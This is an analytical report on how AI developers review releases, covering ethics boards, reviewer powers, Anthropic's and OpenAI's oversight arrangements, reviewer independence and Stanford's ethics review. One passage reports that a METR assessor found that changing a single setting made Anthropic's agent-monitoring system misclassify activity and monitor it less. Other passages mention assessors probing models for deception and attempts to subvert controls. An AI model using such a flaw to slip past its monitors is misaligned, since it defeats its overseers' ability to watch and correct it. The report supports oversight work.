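Few AI companies had an ethics board when Schuett and colleagues wrote their paper, which mainly catalogues ways to design one. They suggest that a board could write the general strategy for releases, check the company's own reviews, commission an outside review, or act like a research ethics committee with a wider concern for safety and ethics. Depending on its powers, it might veto a deployment or at least delay it. They thought such a board would be a desirable extra layer of defence, but warned that other teams might assess risks less carefully if they expected the board to catch mistakes.

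Reviewers with the least power can only give advice, and the developer can launch the model against it. But staff may speak more freely to people who can't stop their project. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, made a similar argument that the company's risk reports are more likely to be honest and complete if they don't block anything.

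Requiring the developer to reply publicly makes the reviewers harder to ignore. If the reviewers of the companion recommended admitting only adults, the developer would have to publish its reasons for admitting teenagers. The American Medical Association's guidance places the same duty on physicians who decline a committee's recommendation, except that here the public would see the answer. A reply takes the developer little effort and gives journalists and customers something to check, but it may also have little effect. Williams and Freund argue that an Anthropic risk report that finds the risk unacceptable but justifies deployment anyway will not cause the reaction that a pause would.

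Reviewers who can set conditions could, for example, approve an AI companion only for adults, or limit it to 5,000 users for a month. This power suits releases where most of the plan is sound, but somebody has to verify that the developer keeps to the conditions. Conditions are also nearly useless for models released as downloadable weights.

The power to delay a release gives reviewers time to get answers without making them responsible for ending a product. If the policy sets a maximum delay, such as 60 days, the developer can plan around it. Reviewers should have to name the evidence they are waiting for, because otherwise the developer may do nothing until the delay expires.

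A veto is the only power that works when the developer is determined to go ahead, and the one companies are least willing to give. Schuett and colleagues expected many companies to oppose a board with binding powers and thought the law might limit how much power a company could hand over. In 2023, the only ethics board they knew of that could bind its company was Meta's Oversight Board, whose binding power covered content decisions. A contract can give an outside board a veto, but if the company breaks the contract, the worst legal consequence is a claim against it. Making an internal board's decisions legally binding is very difficult, perhaps impossible.

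The contract could soften a veto by letting the company's directors overrule the reviewers by the same majority the reviewers needed, an option Schuett and colleagues mention. Reviewers without a veto can still publish their objections or resign. Employees can also threaten to leave, which may worry a company that struggles to hire.

If reviewers have any of the stronger powers, the policy also needs to say what happens when they don't reach a decision. Schuett and colleagues warn that a board that needs too large a majority or quorum may be unable to make decisions and drift towards inaction. A divided panel lets a release through if the developer's policy allows release unless the panel objects, but blocks it if the policy requires the panel's approval. This choice is easily left to whoever drafts the policy, even after long debate about who should have a veto.

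### How developers decide now

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since July 8, 2026, staff experts assess the risks and draft a report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who runs the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about development and deployment. Afterwards they inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints board members.

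The board and the Trust have to approve the report only if marginal risk plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what other available models already pose. A company that relies on it is partly arguing that its own model is acceptable because others are dangerous too. That argument is convenient for any developer, so it makes sense to require more approvals for it. The policy doesn't specify who decides whether marginal risk plays a major role.

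Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months rather than with each release, but adds a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. It must get an outside review only if the Trust asks for one, or if the report covers a model that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The company sends the report to the outside reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and asks for their comments within 30 days. The executives have normally made their decision by then. Anthropic says it will try to move towards finishing the outside review before the board and the Trust consider the report.

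OpenAI ties its checks more closely to a model's progress. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, describes three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. 日本時事新聞 reports that a model can move to the next stage only after a safety review of the model and its safeguards. OpenAI treats internal deployment to staff as a serious step because the model can then access the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code.

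Company leaders still make most of these decisions. Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, leadership accepts or rejects them, and Kolter's committee oversees the result. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would update the framework. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reported that the company considered the original version obsolete for models that can hack on their own.

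Kolter's committee can require safety measures, including a halt to a release, under commitments that the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained when OpenAI restructured in 2025. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI hasn't published its definition of a safety and security decision. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the committee could stop an AI companion because teenagers were becoming dependent on it.

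Google DeepMind and Microsoft both had internal bodies for such questions when Schuett and colleagues wrote. DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee oversaw its human rights policy and played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Microsoft's AETHER Committee, with 20 members, advised the company's leadership on AI. Neither committee could make binding decisions. Anthropic published a framework for severe risks in 2023, and Google DeepMind introduced one soon after that Anthropic describes as broadly similar.

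These frameworks focus on catastrophic risks. Anthropic limits its policy to the most severe harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and leaves other concerns to its usage policy and its research on social effects. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets its critical thresholds for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI research. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European law, covers catastrophic and systemic risks, mainly from models already released outside the company. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) count twelve companies that published frameworks for catastrophic risks after the 2024 international AI summit in Seoul.

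The voice companion could pass through such a framework without anyone asking whether it is good for lonely teenagers. Other staff may well ask, but neither usage policies nor research on social effects sets a deadline for deciding about this release. A usage policy governs what customers may do with a model, and the research often needs a model that people are already using. The developer could run its ethics review alongside its catastrophic-risk process and use the same test results, without waiting for a dangerous capability to trigger the review.

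### The argument over Anthropic's missing gate

Anthropic's earlier policies seemed to gate releases by committing the company to pause if a model reached a dangerous capability before the required safeguards were ready. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment in February 2026. thezvi wrote of the new version: "There is no pre-deployment gate mechanism here. You can just release things." His wider complaint is that Anthropic promises to make a strong argument for safety and also decides whether the argument is strong. A company that judges its own argument can always convince itself to approve a release that matters enough to it.

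The criticism applies only partly to version 3.4. A named person, the Responsible Scaling Officer, is responsible for approving relevant deployment decisions. Anthropic also promises to maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. It will delay a model capable of automating AI research if Anthropic has a clear lead over its competitors, or if they all have strong safety measures that it hasn't matched. Outside such cases, the gate is still missing in the sense that the people who approve a release have no fixed standard that the model must meet first.

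Anthropic gives several reasons for the change. If it paused while less careful developers carried on, those developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, so they made a weak public case for action by others. Governments had moved slowly, and no company could meet some of the old plan's strictest security standards alone. Karnofsky adds in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal of such policies.

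Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to agree with much of it. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and the old policy let it relax its safeguards if competitors lacked similar ones. They prefer an honest statement of what the company will do to a promise it won't keep. They also value the new reports, even though Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. But they suggest requiring the board to approve the deployment of any model above a certain level of capability, which they consider a fairly easy way to increase accountability.

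That suggestion is compatible with all of Anthropic's reasons. Competition may explain why a company won't promise to stop, but it doesn't explain why the directors shouldn't approve each major release beforehand, since they could take competitors into account and still say yes. The competition argument is even weaker for a product like the companion. Anthropic says it needs to stay near the frontier to do safety research, but a developer can't say the same about being first to sell teenagers an AI companion.

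### The companion's tier, date and powers

The companion should get full review because it is a new use for this developer, it will reach 100,000 minors, and the developer may publish the weights. Any one of these reasons would be enough. The likely harms come from how people use the companion, so the model's lack of dangerous capabilities would not justify expedited review if the developer asked for it.

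It is too late to review this model's plan before training, so that review will have to wait for the next model. One reviewer can clear a trial among staff this week, provided that the staff taking part are adults, know what the developer records and can refuse without their manager minding. The developer should send its file to the full panel by the end of week one, and the panel should answer by the end of week four. That gives the panel 21 days, the same time Indiana University's research board took, and leaves two weeks for repairs before the planned launch. If the repairs take four weeks, the launch will slip by two. The developer should not announce the launch date until it has the panel's answer.

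In week four, the panel should decide only whether a small hosted release may begin. It should decide again before general access, using what the developer has learned from real users. It should decide separately, at a later date, whether the developer may release the weights.

For hosted access, the panel should be able to set conditions and delay each stage by up to 60 days. The developer's directors could overrule it only by a recorded vote with published reasons. These powers stop short of a veto because mistakes in either direction can be partly corrected. The developer can withdraw the companion if the panel was too lenient, although some users will already have suffered. An overly strict panel would make lonely people wait two months for a product that might have helped them.

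The panel should be able to veto the release of downloadable weights, since nobody can recall the files. If it misses its deadline for reviewing the weights, they should stay unreleased. For the hosted stage, a missed deadline should pass the decision to the directors, so that reviewers can't block a product by failing to meet.

If the developer refuses to give anyone a veto, the reviewers should at least ask for a vote of the directors before release and a public reply to the reviewers' objections. If the developer refuses that too, the reviewers should probably decline to serve, because they would be lending their names to a decision they cannot really influence.

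## Choosing, paying and protecting the reviewers

A developer can give its reviewers a veto and still make sure they never use it, by choosing people who like the product, paying them only when a launch goes ahead, or replacing the first one who objects. Reviewers are independent if the developer can neither stop them from reaching, stating and publishing an unwelcome judgement nor punish them for doing so. Anyone can check most of these conditions from the contracts and rules before the review starts, without guessing at the reviewers' characters.

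### Seven things to check

- Who appoints the reviewers? The head of the companion project should not, and somebody outside the company should at least have to agree.
- Who pays them, and what would stop the money? A reviewer who gets $10,000 in advance has less to fear than one who gets $5,000 after each launch.
- Who can remove them, and on what grounds? Declining to renew a short term has the same effect as dismissal and needs no explanation.
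- Who sets the agenda? Reviewers who may discuss only weapons and hacking could be fearless and still never discuss the companion.
- Who controls the information they see? Honest reviewers will reach a favourable conclusion if the developer shows them only the favourable tests.
- Who controls publication? The developer may be able to delay a report, cut parts of it or block it.
- What ties do they have to the developer? A conflict of interest is a financial, career or personal tie that could bend a reviewer's judgement, such as shares, a hoped-for job or a marriage.

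A body can do well on some of these and badly on others. An American research ethics board may consist of four hospital employees and one outsider, which ties it closely to the hospital, but the hospital's officials can't approve a study the board has refused.

When METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave it both the final version of the model and one without the usual guard rails, along with the model's raw reasoning. But METR (2026) disclosed in a note at the top of its post that it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post before METR could publish it.

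METR has had better terms elsewhere. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier METR report for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied nonpublic information and let METR publish without their approval. METR still noted that it had removed some supporting context without marking each omission. Someone deciding whether to trust a review should therefore look at the contract for that review and not rely only on the reviewer's reputation.

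### Five ways to set up a review

An internal committee knows the product best and can meet at short notice. Its members can read the companion's test conversations, and they know which engineer to ask about an odd result. But the managers who want the launch also decide the members' pay and promotion, and the committee can fail without anyone noticing if its members stop raising objections they expect to lose. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy lets employees report possible breaches of the policy anonymously, and the company promises to protect them from retaliation. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns in public. But the reporting channel covers breaches of the policy, so an employee who thought a permitted product was bad for teenagers would need another channel.

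A committee of directors, or a trust that appoints directors, has authority over executives that no staff committee has. But it knows much less about a product than a staff committee does, because it usually gets its information from those executives. A trust's main power, replacing directors, may also be too slow for a release decision. If the directors approve the companion against the trustees' wishes, people will already be using it by the time the trustees replace the directors.

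A separately funded outside board, such as Meta's Oversight Board, can give its members the most protection, because the company can't cut their pay or end their careers. That security also protects lazy reviewers. The board's reviews take longer, because outsiders have to learn how the product works and may meet rarely. The board can also fail if its founding documents leave out the question that matters, or if the developer withholds evidence.

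Several developers could share the cost. An article in Tech Policy Press proposes that the leading AI companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, convening the founding members and providing the initial money. According to the article, philanthropy has filled the funding gap so far but is unpredictable and too small. A pool would stop any one company from punishing an assessor by withdrawing its fee. The companies would still share an interest in lenient assessments, so it would matter a great deal who decided how to spend the fund.

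A paid assessor brings technical skill that a small developer may lack, and one who works inside the company can find faults that outsiders would miss. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. Charnock and colleagues report that changing a single setting caused the system to misclassify the agents' activity, making that activity much less likely to be monitored. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

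The drawback of this access is that the developer negotiates the terms, and the assessor may hope for another contract. Charnock and colleagues point out that when reviews happen only at the developer's discretion, it may be more willing to commission them when it expects good results. Assessors who stay a long time may also grow close to the staff they work beside. Rotating them reduces this risk, but new people then have to learn the company's systems. An easier remedy is to have colleagues who don't work at the developer check the findings from time to time.

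A public body doesn't need the developer's consent or money. Charnock and colleagues give several American precedents. Nobody may slaughter an animal for human food unless a federal inspector is present, the nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at each power plant, and a federal bank regulator keeps permanent staff at banks with assets over $500 billion. But legislators must first pass a law, and the body must then find experts willing to work for a public salary. It can also be too small for its job, like the federal office that averaged seven inspections a year of America's research boards. Governments also have their own interests in AI, and may want their national companies to win.

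Legislators can also combine public and private review. Illinois now requires large AI developers to have a third party audit each year whether they comply with parts of its frontier AI law, but the developers hire the auditors themselves.

### How Anthropic chooses its trustees

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is the most developed attempt by an AI company to give some control over the company to people with no stake in its profits. The Trust appoints directors and, under the Responsible Scaling Policy, must approve Anthropic's outside reviewers, so the reviewers' independence depends partly on the Trust's.

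The trustees choose new trustees. Anthropic (2026) announced in July that the Trust had appointed Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and said that trustees hold no equity in the company and are independent of its management and investors. Kahn (2026) reported the appointment of Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs in October and expected the company's stock market listing to put growing pressure on its structure. Trustees serve one-year terms, so a trustee who annoyed the others could lose the post within a year if they didn't vote for another term.

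The agreement that governs the Trust isn't public, so outsiders can't check how anyone could remove a trustee mid-term, and it's hard to know how secure the Trust itself is. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, Yoshino and Lemos (2026) write that shareholders retain "little-understood powers" to override the Trust's decisions. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the blogger loops (2026) reviewed the certificate of incorporation in force before the listing and found no such power. The certificate required the Trust's consent to convert its special share into an ordinary one. The blogger concluded that any way of dismantling the Trust must be in the unpublished agreement, which presumably lets some large majority of shareholders dissolve it. Both accounts could be right, but outsiders would need to see the agreement to know.

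The Trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Swiss business article that calls the Trust opaque, reports that it can also stop company decisions. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese news report on the planned listing, describes a check on the Trust that applies to one of its four directors, who has a special designation. If the Trust appoints that director, or removes them without alleging misconduct, a board committee can withhold approval and put the matter to a vote of Anthropic's employees.

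Anthropic listed its shares on November 19, 2026. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the founders keep 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. According to 凤凰网, this lets them elect the three directors the Trust doesn't choose. Those votes don't let them choose the Trust's four directors, but would give them a large say in any shareholder vote on the Trust's future.

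An empty seat can matter as much as any of these rules. In October, loops counted three directors elected by the Trust, three elected by shareholders, and one vacant Trust seat. The certificate then in force let the chief executive break a tie. Until the trustees filled the seat, the shareholders' three directors could therefore defeat the Trust's three whenever the two groups disagreed, even though the Trust had the right to a majority.

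### Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers

Section 3.6 of Anthropic's policy covers outside review of its risk reports. Anthropic calls the practice an experiment because there are no established organisations or procedures for it.

Under Anthropic's policy, a reviewing organisation, the individuals who carry out the review and anyone above them in the organisation's chain of command may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. These people also may not have close personal relationships with anyone at Anthropic, defined as family ties, romantic relationships and shared homes. Reviewers should also have reasons to be candid. Anthropic gives the example that a team should not rely "entirely" on work for companies like Anthropic for its income, reputation and success. Anthropic selects the reviewers after consulting its directors, and the Trust must approve the choice.

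Anthropic shows each section of the report to at least one reviewer and may withhold only what it must to obey the law or protect its legal rights. It asks the reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days on whether the report has enough information, how strong its reasoning is, where they disagree, and how to reduce the risks. They also judge whether Anthropic was right to remove material from the public version, and whether any of that material bears on their disagreements. They may not reveal confidential information such as a model's architecture or cost. Otherwise they can publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

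The weak point is that the rules rarely apply. Unless the Trust asks for a review, Anthropic needs one only for a significantly redacted report on a highly capable model. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it could replace the company's entire research staff at competitive cost, or that AI is causing a dramatic acceleration in progress. A report is significantly redacted if an outside safety researcher couldn't meaningfully judge its conclusions from the public version. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust can decide that a report meets this test.

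A review that the Trust requests may be private. Depending on how active it is, the Trust could request reviews often or never. Section 3.6 doesn't say who pays the reviewers, how long they serve, or whether Anthropic must answer them. The directors can also change the whole policy after consulting the Trust, without needing its consent.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced that people from four organisations would work inside the company as embedded assessors. Apollo Research is investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce is reviewing the company's own tests for deception and similar faults, and Goodfire is studying the internal workings of models. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* cover conflict disclosures,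 cooling-off periods, conversations with employees, disputes, and publication.

Disclosure lets other people judge an assessor's ties. A cooling-off period delays an assessor's move to an employer with a stake in the review, so that assessors are less tempted to write a favorable report in the hope of being hired. American law, for example, makes certain senior bank examiners wait a year before accepting pay from a bank they have supervised. These rules can make it harder to recruit assessors in a field with few experts, so Charnock and colleagues would rather manage most past connections than exclude everyone who has them.

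Goodfire's tie to OpenAI is an example of one that needs explaining. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (called thezvi in an earlier section) writes about the pilots in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal is decent evidence that Goodfire values its independence. But its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work.

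The terms differ between assessors. Transluce, a nonprofit, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it accepts no payment for the six-week pilot, although OpenAI covers computing and provides devices and desks. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends and can screen them for security risks, confidentiality risks and conflicts of interest. Some screening is reasonable for people who will handle secret models, but it also gives OpenAI a say in who assesses it. Transluce can request more access during the pilot. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals.

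The rules on talking to employees have drawn the most criticism. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo Research can speak freely only to staff OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff.

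Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer on the voice companion told an assessor that the team had removed a reminder to take breaks because it made conversations shorter. Under such a rule, the assessor could publish this only with the developer's confirmation or other proof, such as an old version of the code. The rule protects the developer from gossip, but it may keep the most useful facts out of a report. Apollo can still say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limited its conclusions.

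When Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, the dispute goes first to a contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit board. Transluce can also approach the committee directly. This is better than having nobody to complain to, but every stage is inside OpenAI.

Transluce controls the wording of its report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and other nonpublic information. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The committee will receive the full version. Apollo's terms are similar, except that OpenAI may not request a cut just because a finding is unfavourable. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that in September OpenAI also asked for time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That makes sense for a security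 hole that criminals could exploit, but in a review of the companion, a delay past the launch date would defeat the review's purpose.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but the pilots fall well short of that. Transluce says its access isn't comparable, and Mowshowitz agrees, though he welcomes the program. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project than Transluce's, with six people inside OpenAI for four months. It treats the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of Apollo's work as essential. This right is probably the best part of the scheme, because readers who know what OpenAI refused to show can decide how far to trust the findings.

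### The conditions of Yoshino and Lemos

Kenji Yoshino and Ronaldo Lemos are members of Meta's Oversight Board, so they are recommending something close to their own employer's design, and they concede that the board is a work in progress. But they know from serving on it what a reviewer needs to disagree with a large company, and their list of requirements is more demanding than anything an AI developer has adopted for its releases.

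They want the review body to have funding that the company can't take back, and members with fixed, staggered terms whom the company can remove only for cause. The body should control its own membership and draw members from around the world. It should have a defined remit and a duty to act, and it should publish reasons for its decisions. Some decisions should bind the company, and the company should have to reply in public to recommendations that don't. The body should judge by standards that the company can't change for its convenience, such as international human rights law.

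| | Anthropic's section 3.6 | OpenAI's pilots | Yoshino and Lemos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Anthropic chooses; the Trust must approve | OpenAI chose the four organisations and approves Transluce's staff | The body controls its own membership |
| Money | No rule on who pays | Transluce takes no fee; OpenAI covers its computing and workspace | Irrevocable funding |
| Term and removal | No rule | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo | Fixed, staggered terms; removal only for cause |
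| Agenda | Anthropic's risk report, including what it redacted | An agreed subject; METR sets its own priorities within one training run | A defined remit and a duty to act |
| Information | Nearly the whole report | Agreed models, records and staff; OpenAI decides on further requests by Transluce | No specific condition |
| Publication | Free, apart from confidential information | The assessor writes the report; OpenAI can request redactions | Published decisions with reasons |
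| If they object | They publish the disagreement | Transluce can take disputes over its terms to a committee of directors | The company must obey or reply in public |

Some of these gaps matter less than they seem to. Staggered terms would make little sense for a six-week investigation, and the assessors don't need protection from dismissal when their job ends in January. Their role is also to establish facts, not to decide whether a release is justified. Payment is a more serious gap. Transluce solved the problem for one pilot by refusing payment, but someone else has to keep funding Transluce, and few organisations could work unpaid every year.

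Yoshino and Lemos's conditions also have a gap, because none of them covers access to information. The Oversight Board mostly rules on posts, which its members can read for themselves. A panel judging the companion would need test results, conversation records and perhaps a meeting with the engineers, all of which the developer controls. Reviewers may not know what to ask for, and irrevocable funding doesn't solve that problem. Both companies' rules are more useful on access to information than the Oversight Board's model.

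### A firm that earns 30% of its income from the developer

Suppose the companion developer wants to hire a review firm that earns $4 million a year. AI developers provide $3 million of this (75%), including $1.2 million (30%) from this developer. If each employee costs the firm $200,000, it has 20 employees, and this developer's fees fund six of them. If the firm gained a reputation for harsh verdicts and every AI developer stopped hiring it, five jobs would be left.

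The firm would probably qualify as a reviewer for this developer under Anthropic's rules. It doesn't depend "entirely" on AI companies, because a quarter of its income comes from elsewhere. It also has no "financial interest" in the developer if that term, which section 3.6 doesn't define, covers only shares and similar stakes. A definition that included income from contracts would exclude the firm, along with any other reviewer the developer paid. Even if the firm passed both tests, the Trust could refuse it under the general requirement that reviewers have reasons to be candid. The outcome would therefore depend on the trustees' judgement, and a developer without a trust would have nobody to make that judgement.

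OpenAI's approach would deal with the problem mainly through disclosure. If the firm had to disclose its own contracts as well as its employees' ties, readers would learn about the $1.2 million and could give the report less weight. A cooling-off period wouldn't help, because it restricts people who change jobs, and the firm would only be keeping a client. Working without a fee, as Transluce does, would remove the payment for this review but not the income from other work.

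The AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions for such assessments are stricter. As Charnock and colleagues summarise them, evaluators should avoid significant commercial ties to the developers they assess and any payment that depends on the result. It would be hard to call 30% insignificant. The firm would also fail Yoshino and Lemos's test, because the developer could end the contract after a bad report. A three-year contract that the developer couldn't cancel would remove that threat, though the firm would still want the contract renewed.

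The firm shouldn't judge this release. A limit of 10% of income from any one developer would be more sensible, though the exact figure is arbitrary. For this firm, that would be $400,000, or two jobs, and it could survive losing them. The 75% is a harder problem, because a strict limit on income from the whole industry might exclude most of the people who know how to test a model. The firm could still run technical tests for the companion's reviewers, provided the reviewers chose the tests and saw the raw results.

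### Reviewers for the companion

The companion developer needs a panel by the end of week one, so it can't create an institution like the Oversight Board, but it can still get most of the protections that matter. It could ask a university ethics centre and a children's charity to name three of the five reviewers, and choose the other two itself from outside the project team. No reviewer should own shares in the company or have a relative who works there. Each should list any income from AI developers over the past three years and agree not to work for this developer or a direct competitor for a year after the review.

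If five reviewers each work ten days at $1,000 a day, the panel will cost $50,000. The developer should put the money into an account controlled by a lawyer before the reviewers open the file, and the reviewers should receive the same fee whatever they decide. A permanent panel of the same size, with each member working 25 days a year at the same rate, would cost $375,000 in fees over three years. Its members' terms should end in different years, and only the other reviewers should be able to remove a member, for reasons on a written list such as hiding a conflict of interest or missing several meetings.

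The panel should be able to question any employee without a manager present, and the developer should promise in writing not to punish anyone for answering. Before the panel publishes its decision, the developer should get five working days to correct errors and ask for cuts to protect trade secrets, security or users' privacy. The panel should decide which cuts to accept, mark each one, and publish the decision before the launch.

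## What the developer submits and how reviewers question it

The companion's panel will get most of its information about the release from the developer, so the developer has to submit a written case that the panel can question. Stanford University has the best-documented process of this kind for AI. Its Ethics and Society Review (ESR) began in 2020 to address harms to society that American research boards may not consider. It covers research proposals, not products, but its founders have published the form, the procedure and an evaluation of the first year.

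### How Stanford's review works

In *ESR*, Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) describe attaching their ethics review to a grant programme at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). Most AI research at Stanford doesn't go through a research ethics board, but researchers still need money, and HAI doesn't release a grant until the ethics review is complete.

Researchers at Stanford University attach a statement, often only a page long, to their grant proposal. The form, the *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement*, suggests three parts for each risk: what could go wrong once the work leaves the laboratory, what principle anyone in the field should follow to reduce the risk, and what this team commits to doing. For a sensor that employers could use to spy on staff, the principle might be that people control their own data, and the team might commit to keeping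 the data on people's own devices. The founders began requiring mitigations because researchers in the early rounds often named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely.

HAI first judges the proposals on their merits and sends the panel only those it wants to fund. At least two panel members read each one, one from a field close to the project and one with a different perspective. The panel has included computer scientists, physicians, historians, philosophers and anthropologists. Each reader writes comments and scores their concern from 1 to 5. The panel then meets to discuss the most worrying projects and decides which teams have to reply. Researchers receive the comments but not the scores. The comments don't include the readers' names, which protects relations between colleagues.

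The exchange takes one to two weeks, according to Stanford University's web page for the programme, *Ethics & Society Review*. The researchers' written replies become addenda to their statement. The panel then sends a recommendation to HAI, which kept the final decision. HAI's leaders also settle any disagreement between the panel and the researchers.

### What the panel accepted

An AI tutor for schools is the case most like the voice companion among those Bernstein and colleagues describe. The panel asked how the tutor would support teachers rather than replace them, and whose data it would learn from. It also asked what would happen if the researchers rewarded the system for keeping students engaged over the long term. The system might then concentrate on students likely to stay anyway and neglect those at risk of dropping out, who are often poor.

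The researchers committed to designing for a classroom with a teacher present, testing with diverse groups and consulting experts on educational equity. They replied to the question about the reward by saying that answering it was one of the aims of their research. That is reasonable in a grant application, but the companion developer couldn't reasonably give the same answer about whether its model would keep lonely people talking, because 2 million of them would be using the model while the developer found out.

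The panel sometimes accepted less. A team building a workplace stress sensor acknowledged that oppressive employers might misuse it, but at first offered only to take privacy seriously. After more discussion, the team promised to explain the privacy features of its design in every paper. The panel thought this was enough for the level of risk, though the promise would not bind a company that later sold such a sensor.

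Another team, which was building models for remote sensing, argued that its work would add little risk because authoritarian states already had the resources to collect the data that surveillance models need. The panel pointed out that this was an assumption but did not require a reply. When an AI developer makes the same marginal risk argument, reviewers should ask for evidence.

### What the first-year results show

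In its first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for seed grants. It asked all six large projects and ten of the seed projects (29%) to reply to its comments. It eventually supported every project, although at least one panel member had wanted to veto several.

Bernstein and colleagues then surveyed the lead researchers on the seed grants and heard from 23 of the 35 projects. Of these, 58% said the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to use it again. With so few answers, the 58% is imprecise, and *Ethics and society review*, the journal version of the paper, gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77%. If the review had influenced none of the twelve projects that didn't respond, the share across all 35 would be roughly 38%.

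These answers are decent evidence that researchers can tolerate the process, which matters to anyone who wants engineers to cooperate, but weaker evidence that it changed the research. In interviews about 15 projects, only four researchers could name something concrete they had changed. One engineering team had made privacy its leading research question. Six others were at an early stage and expected the review to affect their work later. One researcher couldn't use the panel's advice because it concerned data the team had already collected.

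There are other reasons for caution. Nobody had measured the researchers' attitudes beforehand, and a few had applied to this programme because it included an ethics review. The survey left out the large projects, whose researchers all had to reply to the panel. The review's founders wrote the evaluation, though they brought in outside researchers for the interviews. The respondents had just received money from HAI and might want more. Of the respondents the panel had not asked to reply, 37% said they would go through the review again only if they had to.

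Grant recipients can't know whether the review prevented harm. To find out, someone would have to follow the projects for years and compare them with similar projects that weren't reviewed. In the survey, 73% of respondents agreed that the review had made public criticism of their project less likely. A company would value that too, but a product that avoids criticism can still hurt people.

The most useful result comes from Bernstein and colleagues' comparison of the statements with the panel's comments, rather than from researchers' self-reports. Panel members raised new ethical issues on 26 of the 35 seed projects, including 18 of the 25 that passed without the researchers having to reply. Some of the new issues may have been minor, but a developer that writes its own list of risks will probably leave some out too.

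The programme has since grown. Stanford HAI (2024) reported in a letter to the National Science Foundation that the review had covered over 160 proposals, worth over $67 million, from more than 250 researchers. Bias came up in 80% of HAI's projects, deliberate misuse in 61%, worsened inequities in 60%, loss of privacy in 45%, and errors by the model or tool in 34%.

These figures count the risks people raised, not harms that happened, and the projects were university research. Emotional dependence isn't among the common risks in the letter. If the companion developer used those risks as a checklist, it might write a page about regional accents in the training data and leave out the risk that a teenager stops seeing friends. But examples can help people who don't know where to start. One team was building a tool to predict whether new chemicals are toxic, and realised from the examples on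 Stanford's form that someone could use the tool to design poisons.

### What could replace the grant

If the Stanford review were voluntary, it would mostly attract researchers who already cared about ethics. A developer therefore needs to withhold something from its project teams until they complete the review, and the obvious choice is launch approval. For hosted access, this means permission to put the model on the servers customers use. For downloadable weights, it means control of the account that publishes the files.

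OpenAI's safety and security committee has used this kind of power to delay models. Not For Private Gain reports that the committee's chair testified that nobody at the company pushed back. It also found no public evidence that the committee, made up of part-time directors, has its own staff. Without staff, the directors may not have time to find out whether they should stop a launch, even if they have the power to do so.

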